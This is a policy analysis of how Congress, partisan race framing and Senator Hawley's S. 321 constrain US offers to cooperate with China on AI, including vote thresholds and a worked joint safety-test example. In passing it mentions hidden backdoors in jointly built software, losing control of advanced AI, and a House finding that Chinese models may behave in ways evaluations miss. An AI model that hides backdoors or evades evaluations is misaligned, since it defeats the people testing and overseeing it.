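# Congress, Public Opinion and US Offers to Cooperate with China on AI

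## Kinds of cooperation offer, and the points at which Congress can stop one

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government wants to be ahead of the other. They also share some of the technology's dangers, since an AI system that breaks into computers on its own can do so in either country. AI first came up at a US-China summit in 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi agreed to continue government talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

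A president who wants to go further has to deal with Congress, which passes laws, approves spending and, through the Senate, consents to treaties. As of early December 2026, Republicans control both chambers, but Democrats won the November midterm elections and will take over both in January 2027.

A cooperation offer is a US government proposal to work with China on AI. Offers range from a meeting of officials to an institution that would govern the most capable AI systems for both countries. Congress's power over them also varies widely. It can hardly prevent a conversation, but it can prevent a shared laboratory simply by not acting.

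### Six kinds of offer

In rising order of what the United States would give up, the kinds are:

1. Talks. Officials meet and exchange views, and neither side promises to change anything. The two governments held such a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024.
2. Incident alerts. One government warns the other of an AI accident or attack. Washington might tell Beijing, for example, that an AI agent (a program that carries out long tasks on its own) has broken into Chinese websites. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, described that case to VOA, the US government's foreign broadcaster, as a likely trigger.
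3. Exchange of testing and safety methods. Each side shows the other how it checks AI systems for dangerous abilities or keeps them under control. The US and British AI Safety Institutes have run a joint testing exercise of this sort; an offer to China would put Chinese testers in the British place.
4. Mutual limits on development or military use. Both countries promise to leave something unbuilt or unused, with or without a way of checking. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and they provided for no inspections.
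5. Sharing of models, chips or know-how. China receives something that helps it build or run advanced AI. The Trump administration allowed this when it cleared Nvidia's H200 chips for sale to China in return for a quarter of the revenue, a deal that comes up in an opinion article, The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.
6. Joint control. An institution that both countries share governs the most capable AI systems, or the means to build them. No such body exists. One example would be a single US–Chinese laboratory with the sole right to train systems above an agreed size. The International Space Station and the ITER fusion project are distant relatives: rivals pool money and skill in them, but every partner stays free to run a program of its own.

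This order reflects the risks that Bucknall and colleagues describe, which are slight for talks but all apply to joint control. Joint safety research can advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival more than the leader, expose secrets, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides built.

The order of the kinds in between is only rough. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon counts as a safety method, but sharing it may come closer to exposing national secrets than selling an older chip would. Bucknall and colleagues judged research on verification (ways of checking that a party keeps its word about AI) and on shared protocols to be more suitable for cooperation between rivals. The United States has also given away safety know-how because doing so served its own interest. In the early 1960s, it gave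 the Soviet Union the basic designs of the locks that prevent an unauthorized nuclear detonation.

### What a president can offer alone

*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, describes three forms of promise the United States can make to a foreign government under US law. A treaty binds the country once the Senate has consented and the president has ratified it. An executive agreement also binds the country, but the president concludes it without that Senate vote, relying on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or his own constitutional powers. A non-binding instrument has only moral and political weight. The Constitution mentions only treaties, but scholars estimate that more than 90 percent of binding US agreements are executive agreements.

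Talks need none of the three. The Supreme Court regards the negotiation of treaties as the president's exclusive power, so a law that forbade him to talk to Beijing about an AI agreement would be hard to defend in court. The executive branch holds that political statements, such as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, need no vote either. Congress has contested that view for decades with little success. In 1969 the Senate resolved that only a treaty or a law could commit the United States to defend another country with armed force, but the resolution had no legal effect.

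A president can agree on his own to alert China to AI incidents the government already knows about. But much of what matters happens inside companies, and Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other and assign technical staff to the job. A promise to Beijing doesn't oblige American companies to report incidents, so Congress would have to require it unless an existing statute already does. The defense bill that the House passed in July 2026 would set up a reporting program for AI incidents, but only across the Defense Department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Federal testers can likewise begin exchanging testing methods with China using their existing staff and budget, as long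 as no law or export rule forbids it, but they need Congress once the work outgrows that budget.

Chips break the pattern. To let China buy them gives up more than an exchange of test methods would, yet the president needs no new law for it, because existing export rules leave the licenses to his administration. That is how the H200 sales went ahead. What costs the country most is therefore not always what Congress finds easiest to stop, and several of the bills now before it aim at exactly this gap. (Models and know-how mostly belong to private companies, and a license only permits a transfer.)

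Mutual limits may need a treaty or further legislation. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, as amended, generally requires one or the other for any action that obliges the United States to limit its forces or armaments "in a military significant manner." A binding cap on autonomous weapons would very probably fall under this rule. It is much less clear whether a cap on training a general-purpose AI model would, since such a model is not obviously an armament. The rule does not cover non-binding statements, which helps to explain why presidents like them. But Mulligan notes that non-binding instruments leave existing law unchanged. If a president uses one to promise limits on civilian developers, a company that breaks no existing law can ignore the promise. Inspectors would also need a legal right to enter American data centers.

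Joint control would need powers over private companies, funding for years ahead, and a binding agreement. The State Department weighs eight factors when it chooses between a treaty and an executive agreement, including whether the commitment affects the nation as a whole, whether it can take effect without new laws, and what Congress prefers. All three favor using a treaty to create a shared institution for the most powerful AI systems. Congress could instead approve the agreement through an ordinary law passed by both chambers, as it did for the North American Free Trade Agreement and, in 1972, for the first interim limits on US and Soviet strategic missiles. No court has established which agreements must go to the Senate as treaties.

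### What Congress can do, and how many votes it takes

Congress can stop an offer that needs its consent by withholding that consent. If the president can make the offer alone, Congress has to pass a law to stop it, which is far harder because the president can veto the law and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

| Step | Majority required | If every member votes |
|---|---|---|
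| Pass a bill | More than half of each chamber | 218 representatives and 51 senators |
| End debate in the Senate | Three-fifths of the Senate | 60 senators, so 41 can block |
| Consent to a treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting | 67 senators, so 34 can block |
| Override a veto | Two-thirds of each chamber | 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 146 representatives or 34 senators can save the veto |

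A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but most bills don't reach that vote unless 60 senators first agree to end debate. Withholding those votes to block a bill is called a filibuster. On July 14, 2026, a motion to open debate on the defense bill failed despite a 50 to 46 vote in favor, MeriTalk reported.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, according to Greene (2026), *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* Even if they all vote together, they will need four Republicans to end a debate and eleven to override a veto or approve a treaty. *Why I’m Nervous as Hell*, an opinion article in The New Republic, predicts that Democrats will almost never find the fourth Republican, because that senator would then face a well-funded primary challenger. The article's examples are health subsidies and the minimum wage. Restrictions on China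 have drawn support from both parties, so the prediction applies poorly to them, but it fits a Democratic bill to fund joint work with Beijing better.

The filibuster threshold may change. Greene found Democratic senators divided over reforming the filibuster as of December 1, 2026. Abolishing it would still leave the president's veto in place, as the former prosecutor Bill Shipley notes in *Thune Begs in Humiliating Fashion After Schumer Makes Devastating Announcement* (2026), published by RedState, a partisan conservative outlet.

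With these votes, Congress can act in several ways. The bluntest is to pass a law that forbids a kind of cooperation outright. Such a law weakens the president's position in court as well as in politics. In a 1952 case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the expressed will of Congress. Mulligan explains that an executive agreement that conflicted with Congress in this way would survive only if the president alone had authority over its subject.

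Congress can also block cooperation with a funding ban, a clause in a spending law that forbids an agency to use its money for a stated purpose. It has already used one against scientific ties with China. The president cannot veto the clause without vetoing the rest of the spending bill. An even simpler option is for Congress not to fund the cooperation, which requires no majority vote. Courts have held that even a ratified treaty does not itself authorize spending. A federal court wrote in 1925 that past treaties calling for payments were "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury."

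The Senate can reject a treaty or consent to it with conditions. If it sets conditions, the president must accept them or give up ratification. When the Senate approved several arms control treaties, it declared that it would consider militarily significant arms limits only as treaties, the form of agreement with the highest threshold for approval.

Congress can also demand notice or review. The defense bill for 2023 requires the Secretary of State to report each month on new international agreements, including their texts and legal authority. This requirement also covers non-binding instruments likely to have a significant effect on foreign policy, so the Secretary would normally have to report an AI statement with China to congressional leaders. But it exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so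 an understanding between the US and Chinese militaries about AI could go unreported.

Review, unlike notice, gives Congress a chance to object. A 2015 law required the president to submit any nuclear deal with Iran, binding or not, so that Congress could vote quickly on whether to disapprove it. The AI Overwatch Act, a bill pending in December 2026, would similarly let Congress block chip export licenses for countries such as China. The Business Times compares the bill to the control of arms sales.

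Hearings, letters and subpoenas (orders to testify or hand over documents) make officials and executives explain themselves, often in public, but don't change the law. On December 1, 2026, after almost 12 hours of closed-door questioning, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. Two days later he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee in a televised hearing. The majority party controls most subpoenas. Democrats will hold the majority from January and can then use subpoenas to investigate the administration's dealings with Beijing.

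### The defense bill

Few measures could win two-thirds of both chambers on their own, so members try to attach them to a bill that the president will not want to veto. Their favorite is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets policies and restrictions for the Defense Department and the Energy Department's nuclear weapons programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process points out that the act authorizes programs but provides no money, and that separate spending laws pay for them. A funding ban in the strict sense therefore belongs in a spending law, though the NDAA can forbid the same activity directly.

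The House and Senate armed services committees each draft a version of the annual defense policy bill, usually in spring. Each chamber is supposed to pass its own version, and negotiators then merge the two. If they use a formal conference committee, members cannot amend the merged bill on the floor, so a member who objects to one clause must vote against the whole bill to reject it.

By 2025, Congress had enacted a defense authorization bill (NDAA) for 64 fiscal years in a row, and the version for that year ran to 794 pages. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA says that many policymakers see the bill as a possible way to legislate on a range of other matters.

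Darrell West of the Brookings Institution says in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump will have to sign almost anything the bill contains, because he wants more defense spending and continued funding for the war with Iran. That is a little overstated, since Trump vetoed a defense bill in December 2020, though Congress overrode him.

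A measure can also be dropped with little notice when the two versions are merged. The White House lobbies for its last changes then, and the chair of a committee with authority over the subject can hold a clause back. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* on December 4, 2026, that three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment had just cleared this stage, when the Senate Banking chairman, Tim Scott, became the last lawmaker to approve them. Both chambers still had to pass the final package.

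### Legal and political limits

A legal limit, such as the 1961 statute on arms limits, makes an act unlawful or leaves it without effect until Congress consents. A political limit leaves the act lawful but discourages it through hostile hearings, lost votes, or a clause in next year's defense bill.

Political limits can change very quickly. When the administration cleared the H200 sales, about a year before Huang's testimony, most Republicans in Congress kept quiet. By November 2026, The Business Times reported, the Republican Speaker of the House saw a growing consensus for restrictions and the party's Senate leader called new limits very likely. The president had the same licensing power on both dates, but using it had become a greater political risk. A statute would make these limits last, because a later president could not trade them away without going back to Congress.

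Some limits are only forecasts. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations with Beijing can bear at present, VOA reported. Among the obstacles to a president's AI offer to China, a law in force is the firmest, followed by a bill that has cleared a committee chairman, and then a forecast such as McGuire's.

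## How Congress came to describe AI as a race with China

Members of Congress describe AI as a race that either the United States or China must win, so that a gain for one is a loss for the other. Much of the political resistance to a cooperation offer rests on this framing. The argument predates today's chatbots. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg prepared notes for his Senate testimony warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025), a law article critical of the framing. Members later pointed to China when they argued for the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. Since 2023 they have applied the argument to AI itself, but their view of what the United States could lose has changed.

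### From writing the rules to reaching AGI first

Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader of the Senate, launched a framework for AI legislation on June 21, 2023. His prepared remarks, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, ran to more than 2,000 words and mentioned China once, when he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game for AI." He meant this as a reason to regulate. He argued that if Congress didn't set norms for the use of AI, an autocracy would, and he wanted American guardrails that other nations could adopt too. But he opposed making companies reveal how their algorithms work, partly because adversaries could exploit the information.

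In late 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. AGI is AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people.

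On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that rivaled American ones and had reportedly cost far less to build. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that set off the space race in 1957. On January 27, Schumer repeated the phrase in a floor statement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and said the country would fall behind unless Congress led the way. He named China five times in a second speech of fewer than 300 words, which Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He said that a country that fell behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere, and that China must not be the first to reach AGI. He asked for investment and bipartisan legislation "for the U.S. to win," and did not mention guardrails.

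Other leaders reacted to the news from China much as Schumer did. The Republican majority leader, John Thune, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas also stressed that America had to lead, according to the consultancy FGS Global's weekly *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025). The South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds was calmer. He thought the country was on the right track but told Bloomberg Government that "we have to stay ahead" (*China’s DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*). At a House hearing on DeepSeek that April, the California Democrat Zoe Lofgren asked for both an offensive and a defensive strategy to win the race, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

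### Hearings about winning

Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on May 8, 2025, titled "Winning the AI Race." In the committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it and not to burden developers with "European-style regulations." In his opening statement, which Lima-Strong (2025) published in *Transcript*, Cruz argued that Washington regulated the internet lightly in the 1990s and Europe did not. The two economies were about the same size in 1993, and the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, a difference he attributed to technology and shale gas. Nearly all of this evidence concerns Europe, so although it may be a fair argument about regulation, it does little to show how China would overtake the United States.

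Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, told Cruz that she was "all for winning," but she disagreed about the means. She wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to help set AI standards, and she complained that seven bills the committee had approved the year before had not advanced.

The House has a committee devoted to the rivalry, the Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party. Its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, called a hearing for June 25, 2025, on "Why U.S. AI Must Lead." The committee's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) described it as a session on the "AI arms race." One of the three witnesses was Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

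On April 16, 2026, the committee held a hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" and issued a report on how China obtains American chips and models by legal and illegal means. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat, also pressed witnesses about copying models, according to House Select Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026). Quaggin (2026), who covered the hearing for the South China Morning Post, also reported warnings that American immigration and research policies might be slowing the country down.

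The Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, held its own AI hearing on June 11, 2026. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott of South Carolina, said he wanted the next chapter of innovation "written here in America, not in China," according to the committee's *Chairman Scott Leads AI Hearing Focused on Affordability, American Innovation* (2026). Quaggin's *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (2026) reports that Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, said no contest mattered more for America's future. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat, spent most of her opening statement on electricity bills, debt, jobs and Nvidia's influence over the administration. But she named China nine times to Scott's four, based on the text in the committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026), because she argued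 that Nvidia was arming a rival. Neither Scott nor Warren mentioned working with Beijing.

### What studies of congressional language have measured

Quotations like these are easy to collect. Two academic works go beyond collecting them, though neither counts how often members of Congress mention China.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six hearings on "Oversight of AI" that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, under a Democratic majority. The hearings included 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses, many of them from technology companies. Leach coded whole statements, each one to six lines long, by theme and wrote memos on the assumptions that witnesses and senators seemed to share. The three that stood out were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its spread is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism," the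 belief that American companies do necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests.

AI nationalism is a broader theme than a race with China. Leach illustrates it with quotations from seven people, only two of whom name China. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned the senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Beijing was making AI reinforce the ruling party's values. William Dally of Nvidia spoke of preserving the US lead without saying over whom. Leach doesn't report how many statements fit each theme, so readers can't tell how often AI nationalism came up in the hearings. All the senators Leach quotes are Democrats, so the parties can't be compared, but the quotations do suggest that the framing wasn't limited to Republicans, even in 2023.

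Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues against what he calls "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country has to give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He traces the belief through speeches, executive orders and company filings since 2022, then attacks its premises: that a technological lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that going without safeguards makes a country safer. His quotations show who has used the argument and in what words, but not how common it is, since he chose them to illustrate a thesis and doesn't claim to measure anything.

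Counting mentions of China in AI hearings and bills, by party and by year, would show whether the race framing has spread since 2023 or whether DeepSeek only made it more common for a while. The count would not show which policies members support, since Senators Warren and Cruz can both mention China and want opposite laws.

### What the framing does to a cooperation offer

Describing AI as a race makes the American lead something to protect, but how much a small lead matters depends on what winning would bring. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the most extreme answer, which it calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most AI research themselves. The country with the better systems will then improve them faster, so its lead can only grow, and it will use its AI to design weapons and defenses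 that leave its rival helpless. If all this is right, a lead of a few months at the critical moment could decide the outcome. Few members of Congress spell out this reasoning, but Schumer's warning about AGI makes most sense if something like it is true.

In a race, sharing counts as a loss if it shrinks the leader's advantage, even when both sides benefit. In a hypothetical case, the United States is six months ahead, and the two countries exchange a method for testing whether a model is dangerous. The exchange saves American developers one month of work and Chinese developers two. Both countries have better-tested models, but the American lead has shrunk to five months. A member of Congress who judges the exchange by accidents avoided will call it a success, while one who judges it by the size of the lead will call it a gift to Beijing. Exchanges will often have this effect because the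 leader usually has more to teach.

The person proposing the exchange now has to prove that China won't gain from it, or at least won't gain more. This is very hard, because AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and measurements of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong. Nobody can show what a Chinese laboratory did not learn from a technical meeting. An opponent of the offer only needs a plausible story about how China might benefit.

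Some who think this way would still make a deal, but later. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who proposed in 2024 that Washington approach Beijing once it was clear the United States would decisively win. China would then accept limits in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Under this plan, an offer to cooperate is premature while the outcome is in doubt.

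These pressures affect the six kinds of offer differently. Talks transfer almost nothing, so their supporters have little to prove. In September 2026, Trump both wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and agreed with Xi to keep talking about AI. Supporters of exchanging testing methods face the full burden of proof. Joint control fails by definition, because a system that both countries govern leaves neither with a lead.

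The weak point in this reasoning is the dominance doctrine's assumption that whoever builds the most advanced AI can keep it under control. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with an "extinction doctrine," whose adherents expect people to lose control of such systems whichever country builds them. For anyone who takes that danger seriously, a safer Chinese model also protects Americans and may be worth losing a month of lead. Washington reasoned similarly about Soviet nuclear weapons when it gave Moscow the designs of American safety locks during the arms race. A member of Congress can therefore believe in the race and still support some sharing if he or she fears an accident in China more than a Chinese success.

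### The same argument against rules at home

Race framing also works against domestic regulation. In January 2025 Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership. The next month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In the same speech he cautioned Europeans against partnering with authoritarian regimes. On May 22, 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a larger bill. According to Abiri, supporters said the country would lose the race to China without the ban. The ban never became law.

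Companies have made the same case, some after changing their positions considerably. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed regulation when he testified in 2023. At Cruz's hearing two years later, he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to have their systems vetted before release, Lima-Strong reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed Cruz the same day in *U.S. Chamber Applauds Sen. Cruz for Light Touch Approach to AI Regulation* (2025), which likewise presented "heavy-handed regulation" as an obstacle in the race.

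Abiri reviewed the proposals for a national AI plan that several companies sent the administration in March 2025. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that a patchwork of state laws could undermine America's lead. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google described a global competition and asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models.

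Abiri puts Anthropic in the same group, which is only partly fair. Anthropic wrote about maintaining American "dominance" and removing barriers to rapid deployment, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Senate in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries. But the company also asked for federal agencies that could quickly assess any powerful AI system, which suggests it wanted more from the government than to be left alone.

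This dispute affects dealings with Beijing because most US offers that go beyond talks, from incident alerts to limits on training, depend on domestic rules. When Congress rejects such rules for fear of slowing US AI development, it also takes away part of what a president would need to make those offers, whether or not members were thinking about cooperation when they voted.

### Whether there is a race

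Some scholars doubt that the race exists in the form Congress describes. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, called it "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. Rendall and colleagues write that a race narrative has taken hold in the United States, but that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They fear that China may start racing in response to the United States. At most one country could win such a race, and it might not be the United States. Uncertainty about who was ahead could make a war more likely. If both sides cut corners on safety, they could lose control of the technology.

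The strongest reply starts from the progress of Chinese companies, which was not limited to R1. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that around the same time, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match or surpass OpenAI's o1. CSIS rejected the Sputnik comparison and instead described a new chapter in the race. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, a figure that dates from early 2025. Schumer saw China's catching up as a wake-up call, while Abiri concludes from the same trend that a lead that vanishes within months isn't worth giving up safety rules for.

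Members also point to smuggling. In April 2026 Moolenaar told his committee that the administration had broken up several rings trying to get advanced AI chips to China. One case, announced in March, involved $2.5 billion and would set a record for export violations if proved, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar’s Opening Statement* (2026).

The evidence on copied models is harder to judge. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, which can pass on much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Within days of R1's success, Senators Rounds and Shelley Moore Capito, along with Altman, said they were concerned that DeepSeek had improperly distilled American models. At the April 2026 hearing, Mahmood (2026), a witness from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, cited documents from OpenAI,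 Google and Anthropic on the practice. These companies know more about it than anyone else in the United States because they see the traffic on their own systems, but they also benefit if Congress believes their competitors are stealing from them.

Beijing's intentions are less clear. Xi told his Politburo in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and in April 2025 he urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. Amadori and colleagues cite a news report that the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, had made AGI the company's primary objective. But China's 2023 rules for generative AI, although softer than the first draft, still require security assessments, algorithm filings and respect for "core socialist values." A government that put speed above everything else would probably have dropped some of these requirements. Abiri admits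 that the evidence about Beijing's intentions is circumstantial, because the government debates its policies in private.

Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. The first, that China is competing for leadership in AI, is plainly true, and American prosecutors have brought cases over chips smuggled to it. The second, that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence, doesn't follow from the first, and the public evidence for it is thin. But the first claim still does much to weaken the case for a cooperation offer, because anyone who believes that China smuggles chips and copies models has reason to distrust an exchange of know-how, whatever Beijing thinks about superintelligence.

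### What each party concludes from the rivalry

Hardly anyone in either party disputes that China is a rival or that the United States should stay ahead, but members disagree about what that requires of government. Cruz and many other Republicans want it not to interfere. Scott is more cautious and wants to "mitigate major risks" without driving innovation abroad. Democrats tend to want government to do more. Cantwell asks for standards and for research money through the National Science Foundation. Lofgren complained that the Trump administration had fired thousands of technology specialists whom China was now trying to recruit. Warren wants to tax AI and spend the proceeds on education and jobs.

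Members divide along different lines over chip exports. At Cruz's hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the winner would be the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts, which is an argument for exporting. Cruz and Cantwell had both urged the Biden administration to drop a rule limiting chip sales around the world. But in June 2026 Warren promoted a bill she had written with Banks, one of the most hawkish Republicans on the committee, to ban exports of advanced chips to China itself. Warren and Banks agree on little else about AI, and both were opposing a policy of Trump, the president from Banks's own party. David Feith, who had served on Trump's National Security Council, told Warren that selling these chips to China would help Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones in other countries.

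Members say far less about cooperation with China in these hearings than about chips or regulation. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has proposed a ban on joint AI work, but most of the members quoted here don't raise the subject. The race could still constrain a president. Cantwell told Cruz's hearing that export controls are not a "back pocket issue" for a president to bring out in trade negotiations. A president who offered looser chip controls in return for a Chinese promise on AI safety would be doing nearly the same thing, and could expect Cantwell, Banks and Warren to object.

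## Bills that would ban joint AI work with China

Nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 321, which would outlaw almost all AI research with Chinese institutions. It is the broadest proposal of its kind, and it had no cosponsors as of July 2026. Other members have written narrower bills on federal research money, government use of Chinese software and the copying of American models, and some of these have advanced further in Congress.

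### What S. 321 would forbid

The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) defines its terms very broadly. Its definition of artificial intelligence includes "any other artificial or automated system, software, or process that uses computation" to help make decisions, collect data or interact with people. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, point out that this covers all software. That is roughly right, since the definition would include even a spreadsheet.

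A "United States person" is a citizen, a permanent resident, or a company, university or research institution organized under US law, as well as anyone they control. An "entity of concern" is any university, research institution or company organized under Chinese law, any company based or mainly traded in China, and any part of the Chinese government, the Communist Party or the army. China here includes Hong Kong and Macau. The definition covers Chinese universities even if they have no military ties, and it gives them no way to be removed.

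Hawley's bill has separate rules for trade, research and investment. Starting 180 days after enactment, it would ban imports of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, and exports of either to China. The bill defines both "technology" and "intellectual property" to cover whatever "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, including chips, hard drives, cloud services, trade secrets and copyrighted works.

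The research ban has no such delay. It would bar US persons from intentionally doing AI research or development inside China, for or with an entity of concern, or with a Chinese national working for one. A separate clause would forbid passing information about AI research to an entity of concern or receiving it from one. Attempting, conspiring or helping to do any of these things would also be unlawful.

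The investment ban would start a year after enactment. It would bar US persons from owning part of a Chinese AI developer or lending it money only if the developer also helped the military use civilian technology, developed surveillance capabilities or was implicated in human rights abuses. *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) omits this condition from its summary, which makes the ban look broader than it is. Gupta and Reddie also treat the clause as a blanket ban, and warn that it would end the work of American corporate laboratories in China, such as Microsoft Research Asia. The research ban would end that work anyway, because it covers all research done in China.

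Press reports gave the penalties as up to 20 years in prison and fines of $1 million for individuals and $100 million for companies. The bill's text sets those fines as the maximum for breaking the research ban, but it doesn't state the prison term. That comes from two older laws whose penalties Hawley borrowed, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the trade ban and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the investment ban. Both allow up to 20 years for willful violations. A scientist who did research with a Chinese university without exporting or importing anything would face a fine but no prison term.

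The bill's other penalties could hurt violators more than the fine. Violators would forfeit every federal license, contract, grant and public benefit, and get no federal financial assistance for five years. The government could also sue them for three times its damages and a civil fine as large as the criminal one. Federal law normally classes an offense without a prison term as an infraction, the lowest grade of offense. Hawley's bill would nevertheless add this offense to the aggravated felonies in immigration law, so the government could deport a permanent resident convicted of it.

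Hawley's staff seem to have written the bill in a hurry. It cites the wrong section for its definition of AI, and its list of hardware includes a "tenor processing unit," presumably a misspelling of "tensor processing unit," a type of AI chip.

### A joint safety test under the bill

Suppose a private laboratory in California and a university in China want to find out whether an American model would help someone make a biological weapon. Both teams would write test questions, give them to the model and compare the answers.

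The laboratory would probably break the law by agreeing to the project, since the ban covers conspiracy. The bill defines research as any systematic study aimed at fuller scientific knowledge, which describes the project well, although the laboratory's lawyers could argue that testing a finished model is not research "of" artificial intelligence. The bill has no exception for safety. Sending the test questions to China would be a second offense, and receiving the Chinese team's results would be a third. Moving the work to Singapore wouldn't help, because the ban applies to the partner as well as the place.

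Prison becomes possible if the laboratory willfully sends a copy of the model to China, because that would be exporting AI technology. Letting the Chinese team use the model over the internet might also count as an export, because the bill lists cloud computing among the technologies it covers.

The import ban would hinder testing of Chinese models, even by Americans working alone. A joint investigation published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November found that Chinese models can behave in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect, which gives people who worry about Chinese software a reason to want more testing. Beijing may also make testing harder. In October 2026, it proposed restricting exports of certain advanced models, according to Boston 25 News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, an Associated Press report.

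The research ban applies only to US persons, so the Chinese university would not violate it. The California laboratory also would not violate it just by employing a Chinese student, because the clause on Chinese nationals covers only those working for or on behalf of an entity of concern. Gupta and Reddie still see a risk for doctoral students who are finishing projects with their old universities in China, and for the American universities that host them.

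Hawley's bill is less clear about whether a federal agency could run the test instead. It does not list agencies among US persons, and courts usually presume that "person" in a statute leaves out the government, so NIST could probably take part as an institution. Its employees would be less protected, because they are citizens and the bill makes no exception for official duties. An administration would be very unlikely to prosecute its own staff for carrying out its policy, but federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, and another president may be in office by then.

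Government sponsorship would not protect the California laboratory. Even if NIST paid for the project, the research ban would still cover the laboratory as a US person, and its penalties would include losing the NIST contract. The ban has no waiver, so a president who had promised Beijing a joint test could not authorize American companies or universities to carry it out.

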